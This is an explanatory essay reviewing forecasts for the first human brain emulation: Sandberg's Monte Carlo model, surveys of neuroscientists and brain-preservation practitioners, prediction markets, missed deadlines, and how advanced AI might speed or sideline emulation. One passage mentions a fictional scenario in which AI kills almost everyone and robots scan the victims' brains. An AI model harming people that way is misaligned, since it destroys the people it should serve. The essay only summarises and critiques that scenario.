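Published forecasts for the first human emulation range from 2028 to well into the 22nd century. They come from a computer model with guessed inputs, a survey of neuroscientists, forecasting websites and individual judgement. No forecaster has a record of getting such dates right, because nobody has yet emulated any animal, so how much weight a forecast deserves depends mostly on how it was made.

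### Sandberg's model

The most explicit calculation comes from one of the two authors of the 2008 roadmap. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, assumed that a human emulation can exist only once four conditions hold:

1. Computers are powerful enough to run a brain model at the necessary level of detail.
2. Some project has enough money to buy that much computing power.
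3. A scanner can image a whole human brain at that level of detail.
4. Neuroscientists know enough to turn the scan into a model that runs.

Nobody knows when any of these will be true. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a program draws a random value for each unknown quantity, works out the resulting date, and repeats the process many times, in this case 100,000. The first two conditions together give a hardware date, which is the first year in which

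computing power per dollar × budget ≥ computing power that the emulation needs

The emulation then arrives on the latest of three dates, for hardware, scanning and neuroscience. The inputs were as follows:

| Unknown quantity | What the program draws from |
|---|---|
| Level of detail needed | Centred near electrophysiology (level 5 on the roadmap's scale), with a spread of one level |
| Budget for computing | $1 million to $1 billion, with small and large budgets equally likely on a logarithmic scale |
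| Computing power per dollar | S-shaped curves fitted to random samples of historical data |
| Start of serious work on scanning | Some time in the 30 years after 2014 |
| Time from then until a scanner works | About 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10 |
| Time from then until neuroscientists can interpret the scan | A wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

Sandberg calls most of these estimates "the author's own guesses". He based the ten years for scanning on a comparison with the effort to sequence the human genome. Neuroscience was the hardest to estimate, because nobody can tell which past projects it resembles until the work is well under way.

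In 20 per cent of the model's scenarios, emulation never arrived, because computers stopped improving before they were powerful enough. In the rest, the median date was 2064. A quarter of the dates fell before 2053 and a quarter after 2080, and only 2.4 per cent fell before 2040. Across all scenarios, the chance of an emulation by 2064 is 40 per cent, and it passes 50 per cent in about 2072. Even these estimates are optimistic, because the model is based on the assumption that neuroscientists will eventually work out how to interpret a scan.

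#### Which condition comes last?

Hardware arrived last in 56 per cent of scenarios, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. Which one comes last affects how much warning people would get. If hardware comes last, researchers will already be emulating smaller animals, so people will be able to see a human emulation coming. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could follow decades in which the field seemed stuck. If scanning comes last, emulation might begin with very few scanned brains, each of which would be the template for many emulations.

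The order also determines how much computing power is left over. Sandberg measures this by the number of emulations that $1 million can run when the first one becomes possible. Emulations start to compete with human workers on cost when that number is about one. When hardware comes last, the number is between a thousandth and one, because the project can only just afford a single emulation. When scanning or neuroscience comes last, the owners may have enough spare computing power to run many emulations at once, or one faster, within the speed limits described in the previous section.

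In the densest half of the scenarios, the number was below 1,000. But in the top quarter it reached several billion, and in the top tenth 10<sup>16</sup>, or ten billion emulations per dollar. Sandberg questions how plausible such scenarios are, and physical limits are a reason to doubt them. At the upper end of the model's 90 per cent range for 2100, a dollar buys 3 × 10<sup>52</sup> instructions a second. The paper cites a theoretical maximum of about 10<sup>50</sup> bits a second for a kilogram of matter, so the dollar would have to buy about 300 kilograms of computer running at that limit. At least some of the most extreme figures therefore come from fitting curves without enforcing the limit.

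Energy use is another reason for caution. In most scenarios, the first emulation uses much more power than a biological brain, and in some it uses more electricity than the world produced when the paper appeared. The model does not include the cost of this power.

#### How robust is 2064?

Sandberg repeated the calculation with a second set of data on computer prices, and with simple exponential growth in place of the S-shaped curve:

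| Assumption about computer prices | Earliest quarter before | Median | Latest quarter after | Scenarios that never succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve, main data | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
| S-shaped curve, older data | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| Exponential growth | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None |

The second row has the earliest dates of the three, but its conditional median is misleading because emulation never arrives in most of its scenarios. The exponential curve gives much later dates because it follows the slow long-run trend in computing and does not capture the faster progress after 2000. Sandberg writes that other data and curves do not change the conclusions drastically, but changing one assumption moved the median by 51 years.

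Two other inputs look doubtful today, and correcting them would shift the forecast in opposite directions. The computing requirement for level 5 may be too high. The roadmap's figure is 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second, which allows for about 10,000 compartments per neuron, while the five-compartment neurons described earlier need about 700 times less computing power. If they are detailed enough, computers would seldom be the last to arrive, and the result would depend mainly on the distribution for neuroscience, which has the weakest basis. The time for scanning may be too short, because the model puts no limit on the scanning budget and a first human connectome could cost about $100 billion at current prices.

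#### What the 2008 roadmap predicted

Some later papers credit the median of 2064 to the 2008 roadmap, but it comes from the 2014 model. The Future of Humanity Institute's roadmap has no median date for emulation. It has tables that estimate when $1 million would buy enough computing power at each level of detail, if computers went on improving at their past rate. There are two estimates for each level, one from the trend in ordinary computers and one from the faster trend in supercomputers:

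| Level of detail | Operations per second | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2087 | 2044 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10<sup>27</sup> | 2100 | 2052 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> | 2201 | 2111 |

A project with $1 billion could afford the same power about 19 years earlier on the first trend and 11 years earlier on the second. Sandberg and Bostrom drew the rough conclusion that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological models are enough. They based this on computing power alone, so it is not a forecast of when anyone will have a scan to run or know how to interpret it.

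The prediction for 2019 was wrong. In 2026, performing 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second still takes about 15,000 H100 processors. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $1 million in a day and a half.

### What neuroscientists expect

In 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists when they expected a human emulation, at the end of a survey that was mainly about memory. They wrote to two groups. One was mostly researchers who had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain. The other was researchers listed on abstracts from COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

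| Group | Working email addresses | Replies | Response rate | Payment for finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engram researchers | 273 | 33 | 12.1% | $75 |
| COSYNE | 3,830 | 279 | 7.3% | $20 |

In total, 312 people took part, and 230 of them answered every compulsory question. Response rates were low, so those who replied may well differ from those who did not. But the invitation mentioned only memory, so enthusiasts for emulation had no special reason to take part. A bigger limitation is that nearly nine in ten respondents came from one conference, whose members are more comfortable with computer models of the brain than many neuroscientists.

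In the survey, 70.5 per cent of respondents agreed that long-term memories lie primarily in connections and their strengths, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". The question began with a statement that some neuroscientists hold this view, which may have encouraged people to agree. Only 45.6 per cent thought it possible in principle to read a specific memory from a static map of the brain, even one that included every molecule, and 32.1 per cent disagreed. When asked what else might be necessary, people most often chose recordings of the brain's changing activity.

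The researchers then described an animal's brain preserved perfectly by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation. They asked how likely it was that someone could, in theory, use it to build an emulation with the animal's long-term memories. The median answer was 40 per cent if the builders had recordings only from other animals of the same species, and 62 per cent if they also had recordings from the animal itself.

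Mild doubt may not have been a common view, even though the median answer was 40 per cent. On an easier question, whether such a brain would hold enough information to decode at least some memories, the median was 41 per cent, but the answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent. Respondents also tended to assume that their colleagues would answer much as they did.

Finally, participants gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that an emulation of at least one member of a species would exist. The medians were:

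| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The dates for a human emulation are less precise than they look, because participants had to choose from a list of every tenth year from 2025 to 2095, followed only by 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". Someone who expected a human emulation in 2112 would have had to choose 2125, so a median of 2125 could stand for any year from about 2110 to 2137.

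The answers are also hard to reconcile. The median participant was 90 per cent confident of a human emulation by about 2200, but gave only a 62 per cent chance that an emulation with an animal's memories was possible even in theory. Some participants asked in their written comments what counted as an emulation, and perhaps many people answered the question about dates with a looser kind in mind, one that need not remember anything. If so, 2125 is a date for something easier than copying a particular person.

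#### People who preserve brains

McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues put similar questions to people who work on preserving humans in the hope of reviving them (*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, 2025). Between April and June 2025, 22 of the 46 people they invited replied. Of the 21 who chose a standard answer to the same statement about memory, 17 agreed.

On average, these practitioners gave a 62 per cent chance that emulation will ever be technically able to revive people who were preserved in 2025 or earlier. The neuroscientists' median was also 62 per cent in one scenario, but they had imagined a perfectly preserved animal with recordings of its brain activity. The practitioners' figure is much more optimistic because they were judging real human brains, many of them fixed hours after death and none with detailed recordings of their neurons.

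Fourteen of the 22 also expected emulation to become available before either of the other two methods on the questionnaire, which would repair or rebuild the body. The section on revival had no question about the year in which emulation would become available, so its answers don't provide a date. The practitioners had to assume that preservation organisations would survive for as long as necessary. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that people in this field are probably more optimistic than scientists in general, since few would join it if they thought revival impossible.

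### Estimates from researchers and forecasting sites

Schons puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s and presents this as optimistic. Researchers would first have to accurately emulate an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a young fish, which Schons thinks possible within three to eight years. They would then emulate a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion. Schons says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would move the human date to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. The late 2040s are therefore close to the earliest date Schons considers realistic, rather than a middle estimate.

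The essay's cost figures are hard to reconcile. Schons expects the first human emulation to cost tens of billions of dollars, but puts the first human connectome, which the emulation requires, at about a hundred billion. The connectome figure assumes current prices for microscopes and storage, so both could be right if prices fall several-fold by the 2040s. Schons does not offer this explanation, but says the emulation could easily cost ten times as much, which would also make the figures consistent.

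Schons and colleagues based the estimate on about 3,500 hours of research and conversations with more than 50 researchers. That is a good basis for judging what the next few years of work will involve, but a much weaker one for a date that depends on a mouse emulation nobody has started to build.

In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014), Eth, Foust and Whale asked whether emulation could arrive by 2063, using plausible scenarios instead of calculating a date. They were most uncertain about whether anyone would develop tiny probes that could record neurons throughout a living brain, and whether the people involved would cooperate or compete. They built four scenarios from these uncertainties and judged the most likely to be one in which emulation arrives and people use it fairly cooperatively. But the most likely of four scenarios can still have a probability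 well below half. The forecast also depends partly on probes in living brains, a different technology from the slicing and imaging that most researchers now propose.

Daniel Eth has since become much more pessimistic. In an undated comment on *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, a small play-money prediction market on Manifold, he puts the chance at about 2.5 per cent, assuming no other human-level AI exists before then. His main reason is Byrnes's argument that neurons affect one another through many side channels, each of which modellers would have to find and check. The market stood at 38 per cent. In Sandberg's main run, a quarter of the successful scenarios had produced an emulation by the same year, ten times Eth's estimate.

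A larger group of forecasters has given a later date. *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019), an open question on the forecasting website Metaculus, had 173 forecasters in October 2025. Their median date was November 2073, with a range from January 2042 to 2207. On a related question, 41 forecasters expected an hour of the first emulation's experience to cost $7,620 to run. That is about a tenth of today's price for renting the earlier estimate's 40,000 H100s for an hour, so they seem to expect much cheaper computing by then.

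Metaculus forecasters often have practice at estimating probabilities, which most neuroscientists lack, but they have little reason to work hard on this question because the site may not settle it until 2300, and most of them will die before it does. They also appear to be forecasting for a world that already has very capable AI, since Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) gives emulation only a 1 per cent chance of being the first form of human-level digital intelligence.

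### Why do the dates differ so much?

#### Different definitions

Part of the disagreement is about what would count as an emulation. The neuroscientists read a strict definition, under which the emulation's behaviour must be indistinguishable from that of the brain it copies. Schons forecasts a generic emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimal standard that is much easier to meet than their "biologically faithful" one. A forecaster could, without contradiction, expect a minimal emulation in 2050, a generic one in 2080 and a copy of a particular person in 2130.

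Surveys of AI researchers show how much the wording of a question can change a forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares two medians from one 2023 survey. The median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, even though machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Asking about the same definition in different ways changed the answer by another ten to 15 years. A survey about brain emulation, which fewer people have thought about, could easily be as sensitive to wording.

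#### Success or failure

A date that assumes success is always earlier than one that allows for failure. The two are related by

chance of emulation by a given year = chance that it is possible × chance by that year if it is possible

Suppose someone accepts the dates from Sandberg's main run but thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that emulation is possible at all. In 75 per cent of the successful scenarios, an emulation exists by 2080, so this person should put the chance by then at 45 per cent and would reach even odds some years later. Someone who saw only a 40 per cent chance that emulation is possible would never reach even odds. Doubts about feasibility could therefore explain much of the difference between 2064 and 2125, even if the two groups agreed on how fast the technology would improve.

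The neuroscientists could answer "Never", so their dates should already reflect doubts about whether human emulation will ever happen. Schons's date, the late 2040s, assumes that work on a small animal succeeds first. If there is a substantial chance that it will not, an unconditional estimate would be later, by an amount that depends on how long a second attempt would take.

#### Money

Schons budgets about $100 million for the small animal, $1 billion for the mouse and tens of billions for the human. The late 2040s are therefore a guess at when scientists could emulate a human brain if someone paid for it. Present spending is far lower, and even the main American programme to map the mouse brain began with $150 million.

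The neuroscientists and the Metaculus forecasters had to make their own assumptions about funding. A participant who thought emulation would be scientifically possible by 2060, but expected no government to spend $50 billion on it, could reasonably have chosen 2125. Sandberg's model includes a budget for computing but not for scanning, so it allows the computers to be ready before anyone has paid for the microscopes. The model's start date varies over a 30-year range, which accounts for some of this uncertainty.

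#### Who answered

People who work on emulation or brain preservation give more hopeful answers than people who study the brain for other reasons. This could be because they know more about the technology, or because optimists are more likely to enter the field. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found little sign that knowledge explains the difference. Participants who rated themselves expert in memory, brain preservation or neural modelling gave about the same chance of decoding memories from a preserved brain as other participants did. Engram researchers gave a median of 30 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the COSYNE group, but there were so few engram researchers that this gap could be due to chance.

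Forecasts at a single workshop can span most of the range. At Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, which had thirty participants, Robert McIntyre of Nectome spoke about the potential to upload a human brain within five years, while Hanson suggested that an age of emulations could begin in the next century.

### Deadlines that have passed or are close

The best-known prediction has failed. In a 2009 lecture, Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led the Blue Brain Project, promised to simulate a human brain on a computer within ten years. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt from a book by Sebastian Seung, describes the promise and explains why it was hard to hold Markram to it. The project had very detailed model neurons but no clear test of success. It also had no cortical connectome, so it connected its neurons by assuming that synapses form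 at random wherever axons and dendrites touch.

Later in 2009, a team at IBM announced a simulation of a cat's brain. Markram wrote to the company calling it a "scam" because the model neurons were far too simple. Seung replies that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and call the result a brain, and that this objection applies to Markram's models too.

The deadline for simulating a human brain passed in 2019. The team at Fudan University met the goal about five years late, if a simulation only needs as many neurons as a human brain. The team estimated the wiring from MRI scans. Emulation is a stricter standard, and nobody has come close to meeting it, even for a mouse. The Blue Brain Project ended its work in 2024, according to the notes for the Prosthetic Gods podcast episode *Uploading Yourself to the Cloud*.

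Eon Systems, the company behind the simulated fly, has set a similar deadline. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March 2026 that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years, or by March 2028. The neuroscientists' median date for a mouse is 2065, and even Schons's optimistic date is in the 2030s.

Eon is very unlikely to meet this deadline if the emulation has to use a mouse's actual wiring, because the American mapping programme aims to have scanned only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. In its technical account of the fly, published the same month, Eon wrote that a wide range of fly behaviour would probably require further training, more detailed links between brain and body, and more recordings of neural activity. A mouse's brain is far larger than a fly's, and much less of its wiring is known.

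Eon might still announce a mouse emulation in 2028 by using a looser standard, such as requiring only the right number of neurons and estimated connections. The company says it is drafting a framework for describing how faithful an emulation is. If it publishes the framework well before the deadline, with tests that a mouse model could fail, outsiders will be able to judge the result, which they could not do with Markram's.

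McIntyre's five years end in May 2028. The talk suggested that technicians could scan a brain down to every synapse within a year for less than $100 million, but $100 million is about a thousandth of Schons's estimate for a human brain at current prices. A human emulation by that date would also have to come before the first mouse emulation or within months of it.

Work on small animals will test the more careful forecasts sooner than work on humans can. Schons estimates that researchers could accurately emulate a fly or a young fish between 2029 and 2034. If they do, the neuroscientists' median of 2045 for a roundworm will probably look too late, although a crawling worm is so hard to record that other animals might be emulated first. If nobody has emulated a small animal by 2034, Schons's dates for the mouse and the human will have to move later too, because both depend on that step.

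## Would more capable AI bring emulation sooner?

Most of those dates assume that people will keep doing the research at roughly today's pace. AI already does much of the work of tracing neurons, and more capable systems could also take over most of the planning, programming and analysis. The time this would save depends on how much of the remaining work is thinking rather than waiting for chemicals, cells and animals.

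### Which steps could AI speed up?

AI helps most with the steps that already happen on a computer. The times in this table come from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which assumes expansion microscopy with microscopes much faster than any yet used for tracing.

| Step | What AI could do | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the tissue | Plan the work and control robots | Fixing, expanding and staining: several weeks at least |
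| Imaging | Run the microscopes and clean up the images | About 16,000 microscope-years for a human brain |
| Tracing and proofreading | Nearly everything | Storing and processing the images |
| Working out how neurons behave and learn | Choose the experiments, or replace some with simulations | Growing each batch of neurons: one to three months |
| Fitting the model | Nearly everything | Recording from living animals |
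| Testing | Design the tests and find the errors | Scanning animals and watching them: weeks to months per attempt |

Money can shorten some of the physical steps. Twice as many microscopes would image a brain in half the time, and a one-year scan would need 1,000 to 2,000 full-time technicians, or robots that could do the same work. But spending more would not make a gel set faster or neurons mature sooner.

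AI could also reduce the number of experiments, partly by replacing some with molecular simulations. These are currently very expensive. One published simulation of ten seconds of a single signalling pathway in a single dendritic spine took about 2,400 processor-core hours. By the memo's estimate, a simulated measurement of how a neuron changes would cost $20,000 to $2 million, compared with $30 to $100 for a real one. However, better algorithms could make the simulations far cheaper, and AI has become very good at finding algorithms.

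The memo's author doubts that AI could invent a much better scanner, but admits to not having tried hard to think of one. The author argues that any scanner has to extract petabytes of information spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue. This is a strong objection to scanning a living brain, but a weaker one to scanning a dead brain. A full set of images would take up about 10<sup>21</sup> bytes, while a description of every synapse would need only about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>. Present methods therefore collect roughly half a million times as much data as an emulation would use, which leaves room for a more efficient method.

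Some of the obstacles are in chemistry. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses the uploading plan that David Dalrymple presented at a Foresight Institute workshop. One participant thinks the main obstacle is finding a way to barcode the proteins in neurons' membranes, such as ion channels and receptors. AI could propose thousands of candidate labels, but someone would still have to test them on real tissue.

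### How long from general AI to a human emulation?

Suppose that AI able to do any intellectual work as well as people arrived tomorrow. The memo contains the most explicit estimate of how long a human emulation would then take. It is one person's estimate, written in 2026 with extensive help from the AI model Claude. The author assumes that AI makes tracing and proofreading almost free, and that someone will spend around $10 billion. Three steps remain:

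1. **Work out the rules by which neurons respond and learn (3 to 12 months).** If simulations work well, two batches of neurons would be enough, one to find the rules and one to check them. Otherwise it would take three or four batches.
2. **Test the method on mice (2 to 4 months).** Researchers would scan at least one mouse brain, emulate it and compare its behaviour with a real mouse's. The author expects them to need at least one or two rounds of corrections.
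3. **Scan a human brain (2 to 4 months).** This includes preparing the tissue, imaging it and reconstructing the wiring.

The low figures add up to seven months and the high ones to 20. The author estimates about six months if everything works the first time, but considers over a year more realistic. The steps mostly have to happen in this order because scanning destroys the brain. If researchers scanned a person and then found they had left out an important protein, they could not go back for it. A cautious team might want to test the method on monkeys first, which would add time.

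Several parts of this chain look optimistic. Imaging a human brain in three months would take about 64,000 microscopes. The world makes only a few hundred research microscopes of the relevant kinds a year, so building that many would take well over a century at the current rate. The author assumes that factories could build them all while other teams were still studying neurons. That may be possible, since the microscopes are fairly simple, but nobody has yet built one with both the required speed and resolution.

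Two to four months is also a short time to test whether an emulation learns and ages normally. To find out how a mouse changes over a year, a team would have to watch one for a year, unless it already had suitable records. The author acknowledges that long-term behaviour is especially hard to validate.

The appendix on laboratory work, which Claude helped to produce, contains mistakes. It says a one-millimetre block would be 16 centimetres wide after sixteenfold expansion, but the correct width is 1.6 centimetres. It also allows 6.5 hours to image a cubic millimetre, but LICONN took that long to image a thousandth of that volume. With the faster microscopes that the memo assumes, each block would take about five days. Neither mistake affects the total of 16,000 microscope-years, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on the details.

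#### Do the gains multiply?

Schons expects AI to speed up some parts of the work enormously, but doubts that these gains will multiply through a pipeline with dozens of interdependent steps. The slowest parts involve handling tissue, and much of the skill this requires comes from years of laboratory practice. Equipment is expensive, and using human brain tissue raises ethical problems that take time to settle.

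AI could save a great deal of time in a project with many steps by making failures rare, even if physical processes such as the setting of a gel took as long as before. If a project has 30 steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of working first time, the chance that all of them do is about 4 per cent. If AI raised each step's chance to 99 per cent, the chance for the whole project would be 74 per cent. The zebrafish project needed hundreds of attempts to get one good dataset, and cutting that to a handful would have saved years.

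The memo agrees with Schons about what to expect without general AI. They differ mainly on how many times researchers would have to repeat the physical work with very capable AI to help. Nobody can know this before someone has emulated a small animal. Suppose half of the time until Schons's late-2040s date for human emulation is physical work that nobody can shorten. Even infinitely fast thinking would then bring that date forward only to about 2037.

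### What if very capable AI arrives by 2028?

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human AI researchers without it. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

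Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it has historically. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the extra speed. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November 2026 was less than 4 per cent in even the most aggressive of the group's own models.

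Adding the memo's year or more to these dates would put the first human emulation in about 2029, decades before the medians from Sandberg's model and the survey of neuroscientists. That seems too early, because the forecast mostly extrapolates progress in AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers. AI that could do every office job would still need robots or people to handle tissue. Lifland and colleagues also call for a pause or a substantial slowdown, which would delay the dates they forecast.

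Other writers have suggested that emulation could arrive quickly. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, an essay on how simulated people would affect society, argues that technologies that already seem achievable could lead to them much sooner than science fiction suggests. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project (the group behind the new forecasts), has two endings. In the worse one, AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030, and robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival" (quoted in Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027*, 2025).

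The scenario is fiction with a serious purpose, and the passage describes storing brains, which is easier than running them. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with what is known about scanning. Scanning eight billion brains in a year would take about 130 trillion microscopes of the kind described in the memo. Most of the brains would also have decayed badly before a robot reached them, because blood vessels begin to block within minutes of death. An AI with a huge industrial base might manage to scan a few well-preserved people by then, but the scenario isn't evidence that it could.

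Forecasters have been far more sceptical. will_aldred (2024) asked Metaculus users, *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* In November 2025, the 76 who had answered gave it a 1 per cent chance. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, can mean something much weaker than the AI in the memo, whose author uses both "AGI" and "superintelligent AI" when describing what it could do. The forecasters may also have doubted that anyone would emulate a human brain even if it became possible. But 1 per cent in five years is very low if the technical work could take as little as one or two, which suggests that few of them accepted an argument like the memo's.

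### Why did people once expect emulation to compete with AI?

In 2014, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treated emulation as one of several ways to build a machine more intelligent than people. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online course on the book, contrasts it with developing intelligent algorithms by hand. Nobody knew how to write them or how many discoveries they would require. Emulation seemed to avoid this problem, because anyone who accepted the argument for copying could hope to reproduce human intelligence without understanding how it works. Progress would depend on microscopes and computers, which were improving steadily.

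Modern AI removed most of that advantage, because companies can train large neural networks to be intelligent without understanding how they think. These companies also don't need a scanner, and they can sell each version while they work on the next. Emulation has no comparable intermediate product, since a partial map of a human brain is valuable to scientists but can't perform tasks such as writing a report.

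This helps explain why forecasters on Metaculus gave emulation only a 1 per cent chance of coming first. A separate question on whether mind uploading would come before AGI also stood at 1 per cent in October 2025. There has been little reason to raise either figure since then, because AI has advanced quickly and nobody has yet emulated a worm.

Arriving after capable AI also weakens the commercial case for emulation. Belkin (2026) notes in *Lena, or the road not taken* that AI already matches or exceeds fictional uploads at many of the jobs they do in stories, such as writing software and translating, and concludes that there will probably never be economic demand for the abilities of simulated brains. The memo's figures support this. Even if an emulation needed only 20,000 H100 processors, the same hardware could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. An hour of the emulation's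 work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's work.

General AI could therefore make emulation much easier while removing the main reason to pay for it. The remaining customers would be people who wanted a human mind in particular, such as for medical research or to survive their own death. If AI had made the world very rich, $10 billion might be a small price for that. But they would be in less of a hurry than a company racing to sell labour, which is another reason to expect a longer delay than the memo's technical minimum.

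#### Could a pause in AI change the order?

Emulation could still come first if governments stopped other AI from advancing. *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, describes the United States and China delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A commenter proposes using such a delay to upload some wise people, run them at high speed and trust them to prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

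Without help from AI, a ten-year pause would probably be too short, since it would end before even Schons's optimistic date. If the pause began after AI could do most of the research, and researchers could go on using that AI, emulation might take only a few years. If it began earlier, emulation would have to proceed at close to its present speed. The memo gives only a 1 per cent chance that emulations are useful for safety and countries also agree to a moratorium, a figure it gets by multiplying two guesses of 10 per cent each.

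The author estimates that if general AI arrives in ten years, everything the field does until then would shorten the wait afterwards by only about two months, because AI could quickly redo most of it. This is also a guess, and it may be too low, because later researchers would learn from a working fly emulation which details to record, which could spare them a wasted human scan.

### Could brain research speed up other AI?

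The influence might also run in the other direction. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that work on emulation would help companies build dangerous AI long before it produced an emulated person. The argument has four steps:

1. A brain has many components, and some are much harder to understand than others.
2. Researchers will therefore be able to reproduce parts of it, such as a learning rule or a piece of cortex, long before they can reproduce all of it.
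3. Some of those parts help to make people intelligent, so AI companies would find them useful.
4. A partial emulation has the power of these parts without the rest of what makes a person humane, so it offers none of the safety that people hope for from a human mind.

The essay also responds to some proposals for avoiding this problem. A secret project might keep its discoveries to itself, but it would have to be very large and prevent leaks for many years. A project that tried to copy the brain without understanding it would still develop tools that could copy a useful piece of it. Researchers could leave out the rules of learning, but the emulation would then behave like a person for perhaps half a minute and be about as useful as a language model. There is already some commercial interest. According to the essay, a company called Flourish has raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists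 hopes to find the brain's "core algorithm".

The memo's author replies that neuroscience now contributes very little to AI. The memo sorts 20 major advances in AI by how much they owed to brain research. Two owed it a lot: the original idea of a neural network, and convolutional networks, which process images. Five had a weak connection. The other 13 had none, and they include the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The author then estimates how far a $100 million investment in emulation would bring AI forward:

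acceleration = neuroscience's share of AI progress × the investment's share of relevant neuroscience

The central figures are 3 per cent and 7 per cent, so the investment would speed up a year's AI progress by about 0.2 per cent, or less than a day. The highest estimates give four days. The author also considers a 20 per cent chance per decade of a neuroscience discovery worth five years of AI progress. This would raise neuroscience's expected share to 10 per cent and the acceleration to two or three days.

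This is a good reply to anyone who worries about a modest grant today, but it does not fully answer the essay. An average over past research is weak evidence about a project that is close to success, and the essay attributes the weak record to neuroscience not yet having advanced far enough to offer much. One commenter mostly agrees with the essay but thinks mapping whole brains does more good than harm. A map of the wiring alone doesn't reveal how a brain learns, which is probably what AI companies would most want.

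The danger therefore depends on which technology matures first. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, AI will be improving itself before anyone has a partial emulation good enough to borrow ideas from. The essay's argument would be much stronger if current AI methods stalled for a decade or two, because companies would then be looking for new ideas just as brain research began to produce them.
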